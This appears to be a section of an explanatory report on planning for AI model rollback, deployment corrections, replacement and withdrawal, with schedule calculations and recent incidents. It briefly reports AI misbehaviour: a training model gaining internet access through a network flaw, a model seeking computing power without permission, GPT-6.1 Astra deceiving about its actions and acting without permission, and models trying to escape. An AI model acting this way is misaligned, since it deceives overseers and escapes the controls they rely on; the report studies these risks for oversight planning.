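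Rehearsing a rollback would show whether the old version still works with current data. Knight Capital found out during live trading that its old version did not. The team could also time the rehearsal and use that figure in its plan. The command could restore its previous model for an hour every quarter while clerks check the summaries.

Manual practice takes more staff time. Reading a full day's share of documents by hand once a month takes the clerks about 5% of their working year. They would read about 1,200 documents this way, and the command could compare these with the tool's summaries, so part of the time would also serve for monitoring.

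### A plan for correcting models already in use

Developers that host their own models can prepare in a similar way. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) took the methods that cybersecurity teams use against attacks and adapted them for AI models that prove dangerous after release. They expected testing to miss some dangers. Others may appear only after release, when users make a model more capable, for example by connecting it to new tools. The plan works only if the developer controls access to the model, so it does not cover models whose weights have been published.

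The framework has five kinds of correction, which a developer can combine:

- **Users:** block particular people, or allow only those on an approved list.
- **Frequency:** limit how many requests a user can send or how many applications can use the model.
- **Capabilities:** filter dangerous answers, shorten the text the model can process at once, or limit what it can do without a person.
- **Uses:** prohibit high-stakes applications or cut off tools such as web browsing.
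- **Shutdown:** take the model off the market, power it off or destroy it.

The work has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. During preparation, the company writes down what would trigger a correction and who decides. In one example, somebody uses a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running only for approved customers whose safety depends on it, and moves everyone else to an older model until it has fixed the problem.

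O'Brien and colleagues let each company decide how to divide authority, but describe some options. Software can act alone where a person would be too slow. Several people can each be able to stop the system, as on Toyota's production lines, where any worker could pull a cord to pause production. Restarting can require more approval than stopping. When AstraZeneca paused its COVID-19 vaccine trials after a participant fell ill, it needed regulators in five countries to agree before it could resume one of the trials.

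Under the framework, a developer's contracts should also make an emergency exception to any promised minimum level of service, because such a promise may pressure the developer to restore a dangerous model. The contracts should require customers in high-stakes fields to keep a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or people. For a decision such as launching a nuclear weapon, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that limiting the AI's role from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

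The evidence for all this is mostly analogy with other industries, illustrated with invented incidents. One of these incidents shows how hard it is to choose a trigger for restricting a model. The model begins to give irrelevant answers to 15% of requests, and the share doubles within an hour. Only a tenth of those answers reach a person who can mark them as unsatisfactory. The company's software restricts the model when 3% of responses are marked unsatisfactory. If that means 3% of all responses, users could mark at most 1.5% at first, and the limit would not be reached until the share of irrelevant answers had doubled to 30%. A limit based only on answers that people had seen would be reached much sooner.

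Companies have since adopted measures that resemble much of this framework, although it is unclear how far the paper influenced them. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This is an approved list applied to one capability. OpenAI's outline for safety cases, the evidence-based arguments it wants to make before training a model, includes the ability to pause and roll back. The outline also requires approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

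In June 2026, Anthropic still lacked some of the preparation. It could not check users' nationality, so it had to shut Fable 5 down for everyone. Mythos 5, which had a list of known users, came back five days sooner. This is perhaps the best evidence for one part of the framework, since a developer that knows who its users are can restore service to some of them first.

Congress may turn part of the framework into law. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A company with this ability would still have to decide when to use it, and its customers would still need a fallback.

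### Fielding a system in 22 months or three and a half

The following schedules are illustrations with invented durations, for a larger system than the command's summarising tool. If each step waits for the one before it, fielding takes almost two years:

9 (contract) + 6 (authorisation) + 4 (integration) + 2 (testing) + 1 (training) = 22 months

A well-prepared organisation could place an order under an existing contract in one month. It could then spend two months on integration while the security office reviewed the system and staff trained, and finish with half a month of tests:

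1 + max(2, 2, 1) + 0.5 = 3.5 months

The individual figures are plausible. For instance, the shorter authorisation time is close to the Agriculture Department's fastest, and the longer one is close to the federal average that the department's official quoted. If the contract took the two years that Veterans Affairs officials described, the unprepared schedule would grow to 37 months, while the prepared one would stay the same.

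The saving of 18.5 months comes from several changes:

| Change, made in this order | Total afterwards | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| Do authorisation, integration and training at the same time | 17 months | 5 |
| Order under an existing contract | 9 months | 8 |
| Reuse an existing security assessment | 7 months | 2 |
| Connect through documented interfaces | 5 months | 2 |
| Start the final tests with saved test sets | 3.5 months | 1.5 |

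The order of preparation matters. If the organisation documented its interfaces before it dealt with the security assessment, it would save no time at first, because integration would finish early and then wait for the authorisation. A manager can find the most useful preparation by recalculating the total time with each step shortened in turn. Doing steps at the same time requires little preparation, but an authorising official may then reject a connection that engineers have already built.

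Much of the 18.5 months has moved to an earlier date, because somebody still had to negotiate the contract and assess the platform before the measured period began. A commander who needs a tool quickly does save time. But if only one project ever uses the contract and assessment, the organisation may do just as much work as before. It saves work when many projects share them.

The estimate of 3.5 months also assumes that nothing goes wrong. Suppose that each of the three strands in the middle has an 80% chance of finishing within two months, and that their delays are unrelated. The chance that all three finish on time is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Each team could therefore tell a planner that it will probably finish on time, even though the project has about a 50% chance of being late.

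It is therefore better to quote a range and say what it depends on. If the authorising official refuses to reuse the earlier assessment and takes the full six months, the total becomes 1 + 6 + 0.5 = 7.5 months. The organisation could quote three and a half months if the official accepts the assessment and seven and a half if not, and ask the official before promising a date.

Records of earlier projects would make such ranges more reliable, but agencies often fail to keep them. According to Biometric Update, Veterans Affairs officials retired SoKat, the tool that looked for signs of suicidal thinking, because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost, and did not document what they had learned. FEMA officials also kept no record of telling a vendor that its model had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling. Agencies could keep a simple log of the planned and actual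 dates of each step at almost no cost.

### Replacing a model in 40 workflows

Suppose an organisation has to replace the model in 40 workflows. Each takes five staff-days to understand, adapt and test, and four people are available:

40 × 5 ÷ 4 = 50 working days

If 1.5 of the five days go into collecting past documents and working out the right answers, saved test sets would remove that part of the work:

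40 × 3.5 ÷ 4 = 35 working days

The difference of 15 working days could decide whether the organisation meets a deadline. Contractors that first heard in July 2026 that the Air Force Research Laboratory wanted Claude removed had 54 calendar days. A contractor with these workflows and no test sets would have needed 50 working days, or 70 calendar days, and finished 16 days late. With test sets, it would have needed 35 working days, or 49 calendar days, and finished five days early. Neither estimate includes time for a new security authorisation or for choosing a replacement.

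Test sets save more labour the more often the organisation changes its model. If each of the 40 workflows needs one staff-day to build a test set and half a day a year to update it, the total over three years is 40 + 60 = 100 staff-days. Each model replacement saves 60, so two replacements in three years would save more time than the test sets take, counting labour alone. An organisation that installs a new model every quarter would recover the staff time within months, while one that expects to keep the same model for years might build test sets only for its most important workflows.

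The total also doesn't show how long each workflow is out of use. If each person adapts one workflow at a time without test sets, four workflows return after five working days, another four after ten, and the last after 50. The average wait is 27.5 working days, or 19.25 with test sets. If the organisation listed its workflows in order of importance beforehand, it could have the ten most important back within 15 working days, even without test sets. Writing the list would take perhaps a day, which might be less work than any other preparation.

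Adding staff may help less than the formula suggests. Eight people would halve the time to 25 working days only if all eight understood the workflows. If the same two experts had to approve every result, the other six would soon be waiting for them.

### When events don't follow the plan

A plan works best in the kind of emergency it was written for. OpenAI spent two weeks in the summer of 2026 strengthening its research environments and having testers attack them. On 20 September a model in training still gained limited internet access through a flaw in how the network looked up addresses, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by IT之家. OpenAI's preparations had not closed that gap, but its general ability to stop work was still useful, and it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

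O'Brien and colleagues therefore want staff to train for problems that nobody has identified in advance, with general severity levels, temporary measures to use during an investigation and a clear person to call. For example, the officials behind the June order against Anthropic gave the company 90 minutes and no details, so its staff could not have relied on a technical trigger to decide what to do.

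A spare supplier may fail at the same time as the main one. Suppose each is out of service 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down at the same time for less than an hour a year. But if a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from a cloud service they both use, that overlap rises to more than nine hours a year. Two models can also share a weakness because their developers trained them in similar ways. In one scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, a company that finds its model seeking computing power without permission refuses to go back to its earlier models until it has checked them for the same behaviour.

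Manual fallbacks can also weaken without anyone noticing. Suppose a fifth of the command's clerks leave each year, and their replacements, who have never worked without the tool, read documents half as fast. After three years almost half the clerks are new, and the team can read about 76 documents a day instead of 100. A plan based on the old rate would underestimate the backlog by 24 documents a day. The monthly practice day would reveal the decline and probably slow it.

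### Would a developer withdraw a valuable model?

Faster ways of stopping a model help only if somebody is willing to use them. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that developers may keep using a model even after catching it misbehaving. A company that depends on a model for its revenue and its own research would lose a lot by stopping, and colleagues can dismiss a single incident as a fluke. However, Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* treats it as plausible that developers would adopt a policy of no longer using models they catch trying to escape.

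OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra looks at first like evidence against Shlegeris. The company announced it on 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, reported that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it sometimes pushed ahead without permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe. According to CBS News, the model was also less likely to abandon a difficult task, so OpenAI gave up an improvement by holding it back.

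Reports differ on how final the decision was. The Wall Street Journal described OpenAI as scrapping the release, while NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay. In November OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The company also hoped to train later models from the same base model, so it was not abandoning most of the underlying work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business.

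Holding back a release is much easier than withdrawing a system in use. By holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a possible advantage over its competitors, but no customer had built anything on the model, and all of them could keep using GPT-6 Astra. The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a delay for safety, but only weak evidence of what it would do with a model that millions of people were using.

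OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in is a closer test of Shlegeris's argument, because it involved a released model. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased one, according to Fortune (2026). It seems to have kept GPT-5.6 in service, since the Pentagon was still expecting to receive it at the end of August. This fits Shlegeris's argument, but the break-in happened during testing, so OpenAI may instead have judged that better isolation and monitoring dealt with the danger.

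OpenAI has also interrupted work it depended on. After the break-in, it paused many uses of its most advanced models in research, and the stricter security that followed caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic argued that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither company was stopping development.

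Developers have withdrawn public systems before. O'Brien and colleagues mention Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which lasted 16 hours in 2016, and Meta's science model Galactica, which lasted three days in 2022. Neither was available long enough for many people to depend on it, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to act as more customers build on their models. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in 2025 is a partial counterexample, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, though they got the previous version back and lost very little. The Pentagon had no replacement ready for Claude and kept using it through months of war.

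How willing people are to stop a system therefore seems to depend a good deal on what can replace it. The logistics command's duty officer had to weigh a possible missed warning against dozens of delayed documents. If a second authorised model could immediately take over all the documents, a false alarm would delay almost nothing, and the officer could reasonably stop the tool at every alert.
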